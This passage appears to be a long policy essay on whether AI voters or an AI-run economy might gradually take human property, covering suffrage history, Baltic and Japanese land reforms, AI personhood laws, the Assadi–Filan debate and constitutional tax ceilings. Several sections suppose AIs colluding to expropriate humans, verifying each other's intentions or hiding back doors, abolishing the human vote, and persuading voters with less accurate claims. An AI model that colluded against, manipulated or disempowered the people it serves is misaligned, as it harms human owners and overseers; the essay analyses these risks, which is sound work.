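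AIs also gain less from expropriating humans as humans become relatively poorer. If humans own 1% of all wealth, taking all of it makes the AIs only about 1% richer. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that would reserve 0.01% of resources for humans, which might still make them extremely rich. An AI majority would gain almost nothing by taking that share, and other considerations, such as fear of the precedent, might outweigh the gain. But humans with 0.01% of the wealth could offer little in return for keeping it.

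All this assumes that AI voters want more wealth, which depends on how their developers built them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have a preference that is very easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. A voter like that would gain nothing from any tax. Salib and Goldstein (2026) give the opposite example in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so it can always use another computer, and even 0.01% of the world's resources would let it find a few more.

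### What earlier majorities did

Governments have given poorer people the vote many times, and the results fit the simple model rather badly. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, compared countries that became democracies with countries that did not, mostly from 1960 onwards. Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about a sixth in the long run, but had no consistent effect on inequality.

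Democracy may not reduce inequality, for several reasons. The rich may keep control through lobbying and party funding. The middle class may be the decisive group and spend the revenue on itself. Democracy can also open careers and businesses to people who were previously excluded, some of whom get rich. If AI voters resembled a new middle class, humans might lose out through how public money is spent, without a dramatic tax on their wealth.

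The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined twenty countries over two centuries for their 2016 book *Taxing the Rich*. They found that universal suffrage alone did little to raise top tax rates. After 1884 about three-fifths of British men could vote, yet the top rate of income tax was still below 10% just before the First World War. By 1918 it was above 50%. Countries that mobilised mass armies taxed the rich much more heavily than countries that did not.

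Scheve and Stasavage explain this with an argument about fairness. The state had conscripted the sons of ordinary families, while the rich were often too old to fight and profited from war contracts, so heavy taxes on wealth would make the sacrifice more equal. Voters who would not tax the rich merely for being rich accepted this argument, but it lost force as the wars receded into the past.

This is somewhat reassuring for human owners, because it means that majorities do not automatically take whatever they can. But AIs would have an unusually good version of the fairness argument, since they would do the work, run the public services and perhaps fight the wars while humans collected dividends. Current training methods may also give AIs grounds for complaint. Bostrom and Shulman say these methods would be extremely unethical if used on people, since they involve no informed consent and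 frequent deletion and replacement.

Estonia and Latvia show what a new majority can do when it has votes and a grievance. German-speaking nobles had dominated the region since the Middle Ages and kept most of their land under Russian rule. When the two countries became independent after 1918, large estates, mostly German-owned, covered about 58% of Estonia's farmland and nearly half of Latvia. Germans were under 2% of the population in Estonia and under 4% in Latvia. They had full voting rights and their own parties, but held only 3 of the 120 seats in the assembly that wrote Estonia's land law.

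That assembly passed the law in October 1919 and expropriated nearly all the large estates, along with their buildings and livestock. Latvia's assembly followed in 1920 and let former owners keep about 50 hectares each. Both states divided the land among tens of thousands of small farmers, many of them veterans. Estonia didn't settle compensation for the land until 1926. By a common estimate, it paid about 3% of market value, and it paid nothing for forests. Latvia's parliament decided in 1924 to pay nothing. The landowners appealed to the League of Nations, which supervised the treatment of minorities, but it did not get their land back.

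The laws applied to all large estates and never mentioned Germans. A tax on "non-workers" could similarly target human owners without naming them. But the Baltic case is extreme in other respects. Most Estonians and Latvians descended from serfs who had worked those same estates. Both governments were fighting the Bolsheviks, who also promised land, and needed to give peasants a reason to join their side. In June 1919, a militia that Baltic nobles had helped organise fought the Estonian army. An AI majority that had emerged peacefully alongside human owners would lack most of these motives.

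South Africa's black majority had at least as strong a grievance when it gained the vote in 1994. Land reform proceeded slowly under a constitution that protected property, and a government audit in 2017 found that white owners still held 72% of the farmland owned by individuals. So a new majority with a grievance doesn't always expropriate the old elite, even when the majority is much poorer.

Bostrom and Shulman raise the problem that if society ran at digital speed and political upheavals sped up with it, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime. This problem could not have shown up in any of the historical cases above. Suppose a typical country expropriates a major group of owners once every two hundred years. If its politics ran a hundred times faster, it would do so every two years. Human owners would then need much better odds of keeping their property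 through each upheaval than the Baltic nobility or white South Africans had.

### AI personhood laws and companies that vote

No country lets an AI vote, and several American states have passed laws that deny AIs legal personhood. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, such as a human or a company. Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. It denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but does not change the status of existing companies and towns (*Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota followed in 2023. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise the personhood of AI, land, plants, the weather or astronomical objects.

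Lawmakers aimed several of these laws at rivers and animals as much as at software. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such measures and notes that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list. The Washington bill followed Everett's vote to give a river legal rights.

Tennessee's law is more directly about AI. Its sponsors cited candidates "in Wyoming and abroad" who had tried to run chatbots for office, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In Wyoming, a man ran for mayor of Cheyenne in 2024 on a promise to let his chatbot make every decision, and won about 3% of the vote. The bill passed by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to FastDemocracy, and became law in April 2026.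 It excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines from the meaning of "person" throughout the state's code.

Other bills have stalled or are still pending. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was not yet law on 21 April, the date of the last action listed in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026). An Ohio bill would go further and stop AIs from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025).

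Rost objects that these laws give permanent answers to an unsettled scientific question. None expires or requires a review. In a survey of 582 AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AIs will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests a law that lapses after ten years unless legislators renew it. But a fixed date for reopening the question might be a disadvantage for human owners, because AI firms could be far richer by then and better able to influence the answer. Even without an expiry date, these are ordinary laws that a bare majority of legislators can repeal, and the Nonhuman Rights Project is already challenging Utah's in court.

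Companies are legal persons, and in a few places they take part in elections. In the City of London, the capital's old financial district, firms appoint voters for local elections, and the number depends on how many people work for them. Companies that own or occupy property in the centre of Melbourne can appoint two voters each. In Hong Kong, companies and associations choose some members of the legislature. In the City of London and Melbourne a human still casts the ballot, but an AI that controlled a firm could choose that human.

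Companies are also nearly as easy to copy as software. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, Delaware, which then let companies vote, one property manager cast 31 ballots, one for each company he controlled. The city changed its rules afterwards. Personhood laws like Idaho's would not prevent this kind of voting, because they don't cover companies.

### Property without votes

Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the private-law rights that most of these laws would deny them, but they don't conclude that AIs should vote. They favor private-law rights for the sake of human safety. An AI that can make enforceable contracts has something to lose from conflict, because trade benefits both sides and a war would end it. But to the extent that politics decides who gets public money, one side's gain is the other's loss, and giving AIs the vote would mostly give them a share of government spending.

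Salib and Goldstein also consider the argument that AIs need votes to stop a human government from taxing them so heavily that their property becomes worthless. They answer that foreigners and foreign companies hold property in the same position. American courts enforce their contracts although they can't vote, and few governments tax them into ruin, since that would drive away valuable trade. On balance, Salib and Goldstein make "no strong prediction" about political rights, but they are much firmer that AIs should have no right to reproduce by copying themselves.

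If AIs became the majority of voters, human owners would be in the position of foreign investors, who have property but no effective vote. They could rely on AIs to respect their property only while AIs gained from dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein say that trade in resources alone would keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands, and that lasting peace requires human labour to stay valuable. People who live entirely on what they own would not meet this condition, because they have no labour to offer.

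AIs that own property might use it to gain the right to vote. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 offers some precedent, because it enfranchised many of the manufacturers and merchants who had grown rich without a voice in Parliament. American colonists demanded representation in return for taxes, and AI firms that paid 95% of a country's taxes could make the same demand. But paying tax has often failed to win the vote. Women who owned property paid taxes for decades before they could vote, and most resident foreigners today pay taxes but cannot vote. Americans who live in Washington, D.C. pay federal income tax and still have no voting member of Congress.

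Wealthy people and companies can get much of what they want without the right to vote. Since *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010, American companies have been able to spend unlimited sums on political advertising, as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. An American company run by AIs would have the same freedom. Bostrom and Shulman think free speech would need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws already limit billionaires and corporations.

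### States that no longer live on wages

Human votes could also lose their force even if humans remained the only voters. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve people partly because they need workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the state and soldiers to defend it. To get them, states have had to offer schools, public services and political rights. Most people obey the tax office and the police without being forced to, and a government that treats them badly enough loses their cooperation. Elections are the visible part of this relationship, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the rest of it matters more.

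The government's dependence on human workers is easiest to measure in taxes. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes, most of them paid out of wages, brought in about 84% of US federal revenue. If AIs replaced the workers, the government would have to raise this money from AI firms instead. It would then have a strong interest in providing what those firms needed, such as land and cheap power, and hardly any financial interest in keeping people healthy or educated. Cutting pensions or taxing human landlords would no longer risk damaging its source of revenue.

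Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax have less reason to demand a say. The evidence for this is mixed. Michael Ross found that oil helps dictatorships survive, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found no general tendency for oil to weaken democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. Countries that have strong institutions before the money arrives, such as rich democracies, probably have a much better chance of staying democratic.

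Alaska is a closer parallel for people who might live on public dividends. Oil has long paid for most of the state's budget. Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980, and every year it pays each resident a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, with oil prices low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature did not have to pay the amount set by the formula in its own statute. In 2018 a candidate who campaigned for larger dividends won the governorship, but legislators have mostly kept the payments below the old formula. The state made these cuts even though Alaskans could vote and nearly all of them had the same interest in the dividend.

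A government that needs no human soldiers would have one less reason to listen to its citizens. Scheve and Stasavage traced the highest taxes on wealth to the bargain between states and the mass armies they had to raise. A state with an automated army would have no soldiers to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues add that if AIs staffed the police as well, a government could predict and prevent protests, and no human officer could refuse an order.

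### Who writes the law and who persuades the voters

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue in such a state but to decide less. Politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. AIs might also interpret laws in court. As the laws grew more complex, people would find them harder to understand or challenge, even though humans formally approved every line.

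Officials and judges have begun to use AI in this way. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters before its sponsor revealed that ChatGPT had written it. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to have AI help draft and amend its laws, which it expected to make lawmaking 70% faster. British officials used AI that year to sort more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. In a 2024 insurance case, the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping", and recommended that other judges consider consulting them about the ordinary meaning of words.

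None of these cases harmed anyone's property, and they don't show how often an AI's wording changed what a law does. But much property depends on details that few legislators read. Britain's leasehold reform, for example, cut landlords' compensation by changing an assumption about who would bid. The text that the council in Porto Alegre approved was harmless, but the council didn't know where it came from and could have approved a harmful one in the same way.

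AI could also help people defend themselves. Bostrom and Shulman hope that cheap, competent advice will let ordinary citizens judge complicated policies, which would give politicians more reason to make good ones. A pensioner's own AI could read a thousand-page bill and find the provision that halves her pension. This only works if the AI is honest and she can tell that it is. Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI's honesty would be hard to verify even when the AI is trustworthy.

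AIs can already change how people intend to vote. In experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, people had short text conversations with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points.

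In a study *Science* published the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

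These experiments probably overstate what a campaign could achieve, because the researchers paid people to take part and most voters won't argue with the other side's chatbot. Rival campaigns would also use similar chatbots, and their effects might partly cancel out. But the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much more capable. Even a small effect could decide a close vote like California's on the wealth tax, where a shift of fewer than three voters in a hundred would have reversed the result. And if AI firms owned most of the money in an economy, the campaigns on, for example, a tax on idle land might not be evenly matched.

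Some governments have started to reserve parts of politics for people. A law that California's governor signed in September 2026 makes clear that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people, not bots, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Such a rule can keep bots from speaking, but it would be very hard to stop residents from reading out AI-written comments.

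## Whether AIs' need for secure property would prevent slow taking

AIs that could outvote human owners might still leave human property alone, because they would probably own things themselves by then, and owners usually want courts that protect owners. Assadi uses this point in *The case for AI property rights* to argue that AIs should be allowed to earn wages and hold land, shares and bonds. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, and last revised the essay in January 2026.

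Suppose AIs acquire property under the same laws as humans, and a coalition of them then takes everything humans own. Every AI outside the coalition would wonder whether it was next, and so would some inside it. Owners who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so there would soon be less to buy, even for the AIs that took the property. AIs that foresee this will respect human property even if taking it would be easy.

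The argument doesn't require AIs to like humans or, unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, to need human labour. An AI that wanted only paperclips could still work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. Assadi sees secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to. He doubts that it comes from human instinct, since many hunter-gatherers used ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder to force skilled hunters to share their kills.

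Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Split equally, the $1 trillion would give every other American about $3,000. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't seize this property is that nobody's property would be safe afterwards.

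The argument fails if only one AI matters, because that AI would have no other owners to frighten. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats that situation as quite plausible. One AI might make a breakthrough and dominate its rivals, or several might jointly build a single successor to pursue all their goals. Assadi accepts that property rights wouldn't help humans in that case. He puts the chance that AI will improve its own software in a runaway process at 5% to 10%, and otherwise expects AIs to gain power gradually, inside human institutions.

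### What happened in Russia

Assadi cites war communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921, as evidence that total expropriation ruins an economy. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. In a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 48 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60% of their people.

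These figures are fairly accurate. Alec Nove's *An Economic History of the U.S.S.R.* puts the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at 21% of its 1913 level and farm output at 60%. Output for all industry, including small workshops, was 31% of its 1913 level. The 80% fall is therefore right for big factories but somewhat too large for industry as a whole.

It is much harder to say how much of the collapse the policy caused. Russia had just lost a world war and was fighting a civil war, foreign powers blockaded its ports, and for long periods the Bolsheviks did not control the main coalfields and oilfields.

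In March 1921 Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax in kind and let peasants sell the rest of their crops. Private trade and small workshops returned, and output recovered to roughly its 1913 level by the late 1920s. The state kept the land and the large factories, and the old landlords and shareholders got nothing back. The recovery evidently depended on peasants believing that they could keep what they grew, but not on restoring the property of rentiers.

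From 1929, however, Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms and took their land and livestock too, and millions died in the famine that followed. The peasants who had shared out the landlords' estates in 1917 therefore had good reason to worry that the precedent would be used against them.

### Idle owners and useful ones

Filan made a similar distinction between working and idle owners in the AXRP interview. If property rights matter because they encourage work and investment, AIs have little reason to extend them to humans who do neither. They could stop protecting owners who contribute nothing while still protecting everyone else, and working AIs would have no reason to worry. A working AI might not imagine itself in a human pensioner's position, whereas an ordinary American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's.

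The Bolsheviks wrote this distinction into their 1918 constitution, which included the principle "he who does not work, neither shall he eat" and took the vote away from people who lived on interest, rent or profits.

Assadi replied that an AI with a job today will probably be obsolete later. He imagined weak, medium and strong AIs dividing the work among them. Once newer models replaced the weak AIs, the weak AIs would be in the same position as humans, with savings but nothing useful to do. An AI that foresaw this would not want a rule under which the useless may lose everything.

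This is a good reply, but it assumes a lot about what AIs would want. Both men noted that developers have little reason to build a worker that looks forward to retirement. An AI that expects its owner to delete it when a better model arrives has no retirement to save for. An AI that can upgrade itself indefinitely may never become obsolete. Assadi answered that humans might be able to upgrade themselves too, though Filan thought that engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas brains did not evolve to be.

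Filan and Assadi also considered a case in which AIs so good that nothing could ever replace them do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. If the strong AIs took human property, the weaker ones might fear for their own and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. This would make conquest more tempting for them than for Americans, who could not fill Alaska with copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first. He added that an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, in which case the strong AIs would have to build more of them.

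### The farmer and the hen

A retired AI has reason to worry only if the AIs that took human property might take its property too. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that they wouldn't. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from people. Similarly, two AIs could agree never to take each other's property, and neither would think worse of the other for taking a human's.

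AIs might be able to trust one another without relying on past behaviour. They could inspect each other's minds for any intention to steal, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly supervise the building of a third AI that they trusted to enforce their agreement. Humans would have no part in such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them. If inspection worked, an AI could confirm that its partners meant to take only human property, and it would no longer fear that its own would be taken next.

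Assadi doubts that inspection would work that well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and a party to a jointly built AI could hide a back door in it. Even perfectly rational parties also fail to strike a bargain when one can't reveal what it knows without giving up an advantage, or can't commit to keeping a promise. Less capable AIs might be no better than humans at checking a design, so they would still have reason to worry.

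Assadi has a simpler answer to comparisons with animals, which is that people can't bargain with a hen. He takes an example from the researcher Katja Grace, that people would gladly pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand the bargain. Humans already understand trade and property, and Assadi thinks that is enough for their property to be respected. Amazon doesn't take the property of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he may never understand the contracts and software it uses.

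The example of the ice cream seller is less reassuring than it seems. Amazon couldn't lawfully take his cart even if it wanted to, because a government that neither of them controls would stop it. Humans would lack that protection if their government answered to AIs. City councils also put street vendors out of business with permits and fees, often to the benefit of larger shops, without making shopkeepers fear for their own premises.

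The blogger thezvi expects AIs to coordinate against only human property if humans are not losing their wealth fast enough, and thinks this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power. American slavery shows how long a legal system can protect one group's property rights while denying another's. For about two centuries, colonies and then states protected white people's property reasonably well while treating most Black people as property. Few white owners seem to have feared that they would be enslaved next, since the law clearly separated them from the people it enslaved.

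Assadi replies that people can divide the world in many ways and that most of these divisions never lead to war. Britons and Germans had a lot in common in 1914, yet they fought each other alongside allies who were far more foreign to them. AIs that had worked for decades in firms with human owners might similarly side with those humans against a rival firm's AIs.

He also points out that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands until 1948. The closest case he finds to a rational total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where the settlers had vastly better technology, they shared no legal system with the Tasmanians, and there was no Tasmanian government to negotiate with. He expects AIs to develop under human property law, which would make total expropriation less likely.

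Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement answers this argument with the example of a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. Nobody could predict how or when the humans would change this, but few people would expect it to last. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) similarly argues that property rights rest on power and would not survive superintelligence. The mouse example gives good reason to doubt that a similar arrangement between humans and AIs would be permanent, but it is a poor guide to how the arrangement would end, because humans, unlike mice, can hire lawyers, buy shares and go into business with some of the AIs.

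### A tax that might catch the voters too

AIs could ruin human owners without seizing anything. In an online debate about taxes on land or even atoms, one participant imagined eight billion idle humans in a state with eight trillion working AIs, and compared the humans to retirees. Young people could vote to kill the old and share out their savings, but they hope to retire one day, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against people with so much accumulated power. Of these restraints, only the difficulty of organising might apply to AIs, and probably not for long.

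Another participant replied that others could then do the same to the AIs. On this view, firm property rights are stable when nobody knows who will hold power next and owners either dislike risk or gain from investment and trade. The critic asked how much risk aversion and trade this would take. The participant answered only that larger and more advanced societies have historically had stronger property rights.

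As a rough calculation, suppose humans own 10% of all wealth, every asset earns 5% a year, and these shares stay constant. The government taxes the wealth of non-workers at 2% a year and gives the money to working AIs in proportion to what they own. This raises a working AI's income from its assets by 4.4%, but once the AI becomes obsolete, the tax takes 40% of that income.

If the AI expects to be obsolete in ten years, the tax brings it a gain worth 1.7% of its wealth today and a later loss worth about 25%, so it should vote against the tax. It should vote in favour only if it expects to work for more than 47 years. If humans own 1%, the threshold rises to 94 years, because there is less to gain from them. If assets earn 20% a year and humans own 10%, the threshold falls to 13 years, because an owner who can earn that much cares less about distant losses.

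The threshold doesn't depend on the tax rate, because halving the rate halves both the gain and the loss. So the fear of being next can deter a small tax as well as a ruinous one, which makes Assadi's argument more useful to human owners than his examples of sudden seizure suggest. But the fear disappears if the law protects AIs that have stopped working. For example, a tax that exempts anybody who has ever worked for an AI firm would give the voters the same 4.4% and cost them nothing later.

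### Taking a little at a time

Sudden seizure also frightens investors in a way that ordinary politics does not. Americans have not expropriated Alaska. But in a normal year, federal taxes and spending move tens of billions of dollars from richer states such as New Jersey and Massachusetts to poorer ones, and people in New Jersey keep investing.

Assadi told AXRP that Thomas Jefferson's plan to acquire most Native American land was economically rational, though he did not call it just. Jefferson wanted Native American nations to take up modern farming so that they would need much less land, perhaps a tenth of what they had, and then give up the rest in what Assadi called a "semi-coerced sale". Andrew Jackson later broke the government's promises and drove the Cherokee from their land. Assadi considers this irrational because it gave nations further west good reason not to trust any American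 offer. An AI that reasoned as Jefferson did might leave human landowners with a tenth of their land and some payment for the rest.

Several governments took a great deal from owners after 1945 without deterring investment. Despite capital levies, rent controls and financial repression, output grew from 1950 to 1973 by about 5% a year in France, nearly 6% in West Germany and over 9% in Japan. Reconstruction and American technology explain much of this growth, and lighter taxes might have made it faster. Even so, investors did not lose confidence the way they did in Russia.

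Japan's land reform comes closest to a case where the law took property only from idle owners. From 1947 the government bought the farmland of absentee landlords, and most of what resident landlords rented out, and sold it to the tenants. It paid in long-term bonds at prices based on 1945 values, and rapid inflation left the landlords with very little. Tenants worked about 46% of Japan's farmland before the reform and about 10% by 1950. In 1953 the country's supreme court ruled that the landlords had received just compensation. The new owners and Japan's manufacturers invested heavily afterward, so they evidently did not expect their own property to be taken next. It probably helped that the American occupiers had pushed the reform through and then left, which made a repeat unlikely.

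These governments also tended to take from existing property and spare new investment, as France did when it kept rent controls on old flats but exempted new buildings. This is a sensible way to reassure investors. In an economy run by AIs, however, humans would own mostly old assets, and AIs would do most of the new investing. A government could therefore tax old land and bonds heavily and exempt new factories, with little risk of alarming AI investors.

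Even voters who expect a tax to reach them eventually may not resist it if it spreads slowly enough. In 1983 Congress made part of Social Security pensions taxable for single people with incomes above $25,000, and did not tie the threshold to inflation. Fewer than a tenth of recipients paid the tax at first, but about half did by the early 2020s. Nearly every American worker expects to draw this pension, yet Congress has never raised the threshold. The tax helps pay for the pensions, which makes it easier to accept than a tax that benefits someone else. But AIs could plausibly defend a tax on human savings in similar terms.

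### How investors respond to small losses

Small, repeated losses discourage investment when investors expect to bear them. Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff studied this in *Property Rights and Finance* (2002), using a 1997 survey of about 300 manufacturing firms in each of Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine. Managers answered questions about bribes, protection payments and whether the courts could enforce contracts. The economists compared these answers with the share of profits each firm reinvested. Firms with the least secure property reinvested nearly 40% less than firms with the most secure, and access to bank loans did not make up for the difference.

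Forty per cent is a large effect for payments that took only part of a firm's profits. Some of the effect may reflect managers' temperament, since a pessimistic manager might both report more bribes and invest less.

Hanan Jacoby, Guo Li and Scott Rozelle found a smaller effect in a 2002 study of northern China, where villages periodically took plots back from some households and gave them to others. Farmers put less organic fertiliser, which improves the soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. But the economists calculated that guaranteeing everyone's plots would have raised efficiency only slightly.

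People in both studies feared for their own property, so neither study tests whether AI investors would hold back because the law had taken something from humans, as Assadi's argument requires. When rent control made developers pull back from St. Paul, the city could address their main complaint by exempting new buildings, without restoring what existing landlords had lost.

### What AIs would gain, and what they might fear

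A precedent deters AIs only if it could cost them more than they would gain from human property. Suppose they take everything humans own and share it in proportion to their own wealth, and that this creates a small extra chance each year that an AI will lose everything. If assets earn 5% a year, these are the risks at which an AI would break even:

| Human share of all wealth | Increase in AIs' wealth | Extra yearly risk that cancels it |
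|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 1 in 180 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 in 200,000 |

Humans would therefore be in much more danger while they still owned 10% than once they owned only 0.01%, especially if they had already lost most of their political power.

These averages leave out the AIs with the most to gain. Humans with 0.01% of all wealth might own land that one AI firm badly wants, such as a plot beside a power station. That firm would lobby hard for a compulsory purchase law, and other AIs might not care enough to oppose it. Filan also worried that expropriation could spread once somebody started it, even if each AI had only a 0.5% chance of trying. With 139 AIs acting independently, there is about a 50% chance that at least one would try. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

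AIs might have a stronger motive to abolish the human vote than to take human property. Suppose only humans can vote, humans own 1% of all wealth and AIs own the rest. A law that moved a tenth of AI wealth to humans would make humans about eleven times as rich. If AIs thought such a law had a one in a hundred chance of passing each year, the threat would reduce the value of their wealth by about 2%, assuming a 5% return. That is twice what they would gain by taking everything humans own.

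thezvi notices a tension of this kind in Trammell and Patel's essay, which assumes that property rights will last but calls for heavy taxes on wealth. To an AI, a tax that humans designed to share the gains of automation could look much like the land taxes that humans fear from AIs.

Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever humans do, because they will earn more and invest it. He told AXRP that humans would have no reason to fight AIs over this. If humans fought anyway, or denied AIs all rights, he thought humans might eventually end up like the Cherokee, with less than they were supposed to get but still something. In his essay, he also warns that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

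Humans could not safely promise never to tax AIs, because people without assets would need some of the revenue to live on. They could instead promise to tax human and AI wealth by the same rules. That promise would reassure AIs only if a human majority could not easily undo it, and it would protect humans later only if an AI majority could not easily undo it either.

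## Legal protections for weak owners

Legislators can entrench a promise of equal taxation, which means making it harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote. But an entrenched rule blocks only the kind of loss it describes, so owners need several such rules.

| How owners lose | Usual protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | A duty to pay compensation | Rules that leave the property some value, and low price formulas |
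| Confiscatory tax | A ceiling on tax as a share of income | How the law measures income |
| Inflation | Claims tied to a price index | Who controls the index |
| Changed terms | A ban on retroactive law | New rules for payments not yet due |
| Hostile majorities | Supermajorities or reserved seats | Losses that need no new law, and officials who ignore the rule |

India's parliament removed an entrenched compensation clause in stages. The 1950 constitution promised compensation to owners whose property the state took, and amending it required two-thirds of the votes cast in each house. In 1951, after a court struck down a law against big landlords, parliament shielded land reform from such challenges. In 1955 it stopped courts from asking whether compensation was adequate, and in 1971 it replaced the word "compensation" with "amount". In 1978 a different government removed property from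 the list of fundamental rights. Indians kept a right not to lose property except by law, but that right doesn't protect them from a law that takes their property. There was a good case for land reform, since many tenants were desperately poor, but the later amendments reached well beyond landlords.

### Equal rules and unequal returns

A rule that the law must treat all owners alike would block a tax that explicitly singled out humans, but not a 10% wealth tax on every owner. Firms earning 20% on their assets could pay that tax out of income, while people earning 4% could not.

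Equality rules also let legislatures decide which owners count as alike. In *Loi de finances pour 2014* (2013), the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, ruled that parliament may treat different situations differently if the difference in treatment relates directly to the law's purpose. German legislators have wide discretion over tax rates, but the Federal Constitutional Court requires them to justify taxing one kind of income more heavily than another. A government that exempted AI-run factories from tax could probably satisfy both courts by saying it wanted more investment.

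Dutch savers won a court case against a tax on assumed returns. From 2017 the Netherlands taxed people on the return it assumed they had earned, based on a standard mix of savings and riskier investments for each level of wealth. Bank accounts paid almost no interest, so a cautious saver could owe more in tax than the account had earned. In December 2021 the Dutch supreme court ruled that this violated savers' rights to property and equal treatment under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2024 it found that the government's replacement formula still overtaxed people whose actual return was lower than the assumed one.

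### Tax ceilings

A ceiling set as a share of each owner's return avoids the problem, because nobody has to sell capital to pay the tax. If taxes may take at most half of the return, an asset that earns 4% a year can be taxed at up to 2% of its value each year, and one that earns 20% can be taxed at up to 10%.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close to adopting this rule in 1995, in a case about a yearly wealth tax that owners paid on top of income tax. It wrote that the two taxes together should leave the owner roughly half of the wealth's expected return. The court based this "half-division principle" on a constitutional clause under which the use of property "shall also serve the public good". It struck down the wealth tax for another reason, because the tax office valued houses at decades-old prices and shares at current ones. Germany has not levied the tax since 1996.

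The principle lasted only until 2006. In 1994 a business owner and his wife had a taxable income of 622,878 marks, on which they owed 260,262 in income tax, and he also owed 112,836 in local trade tax. Together the taxes equalled about 60% of their taxable income, and he argued that the constitution allowed at most half. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected his complaint in its *Order of 18 January 2006*. It held that the 1995 ruling had concerned only wealth tax and had set no binding limit even there. Taxes must still be proportionate, and people with high incomes must keep enough income to use freely, but the court gave no figure.

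*Regulating government (’s share)* argues that the 50% rule never had a convincing basis in the German constitution and was a political move by the court. German law still has a limit of last resort, because a tax that owners can pay only out of the property itself may violate the right to property. *Constitutional Review of Tax Laws* says such taxes are possible in theory but hardly ever happen.

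A ceiling based on expected returns would also give little protection to people with low returns in an economy of AI firms. If most capital earned 20%, officials could reasonably call 20% the expected return, and a rule meant to let owners keep half their income would allow a wealth tax of 10%. A person whose capital earned 4% would then pay two and a half times that income in tax.

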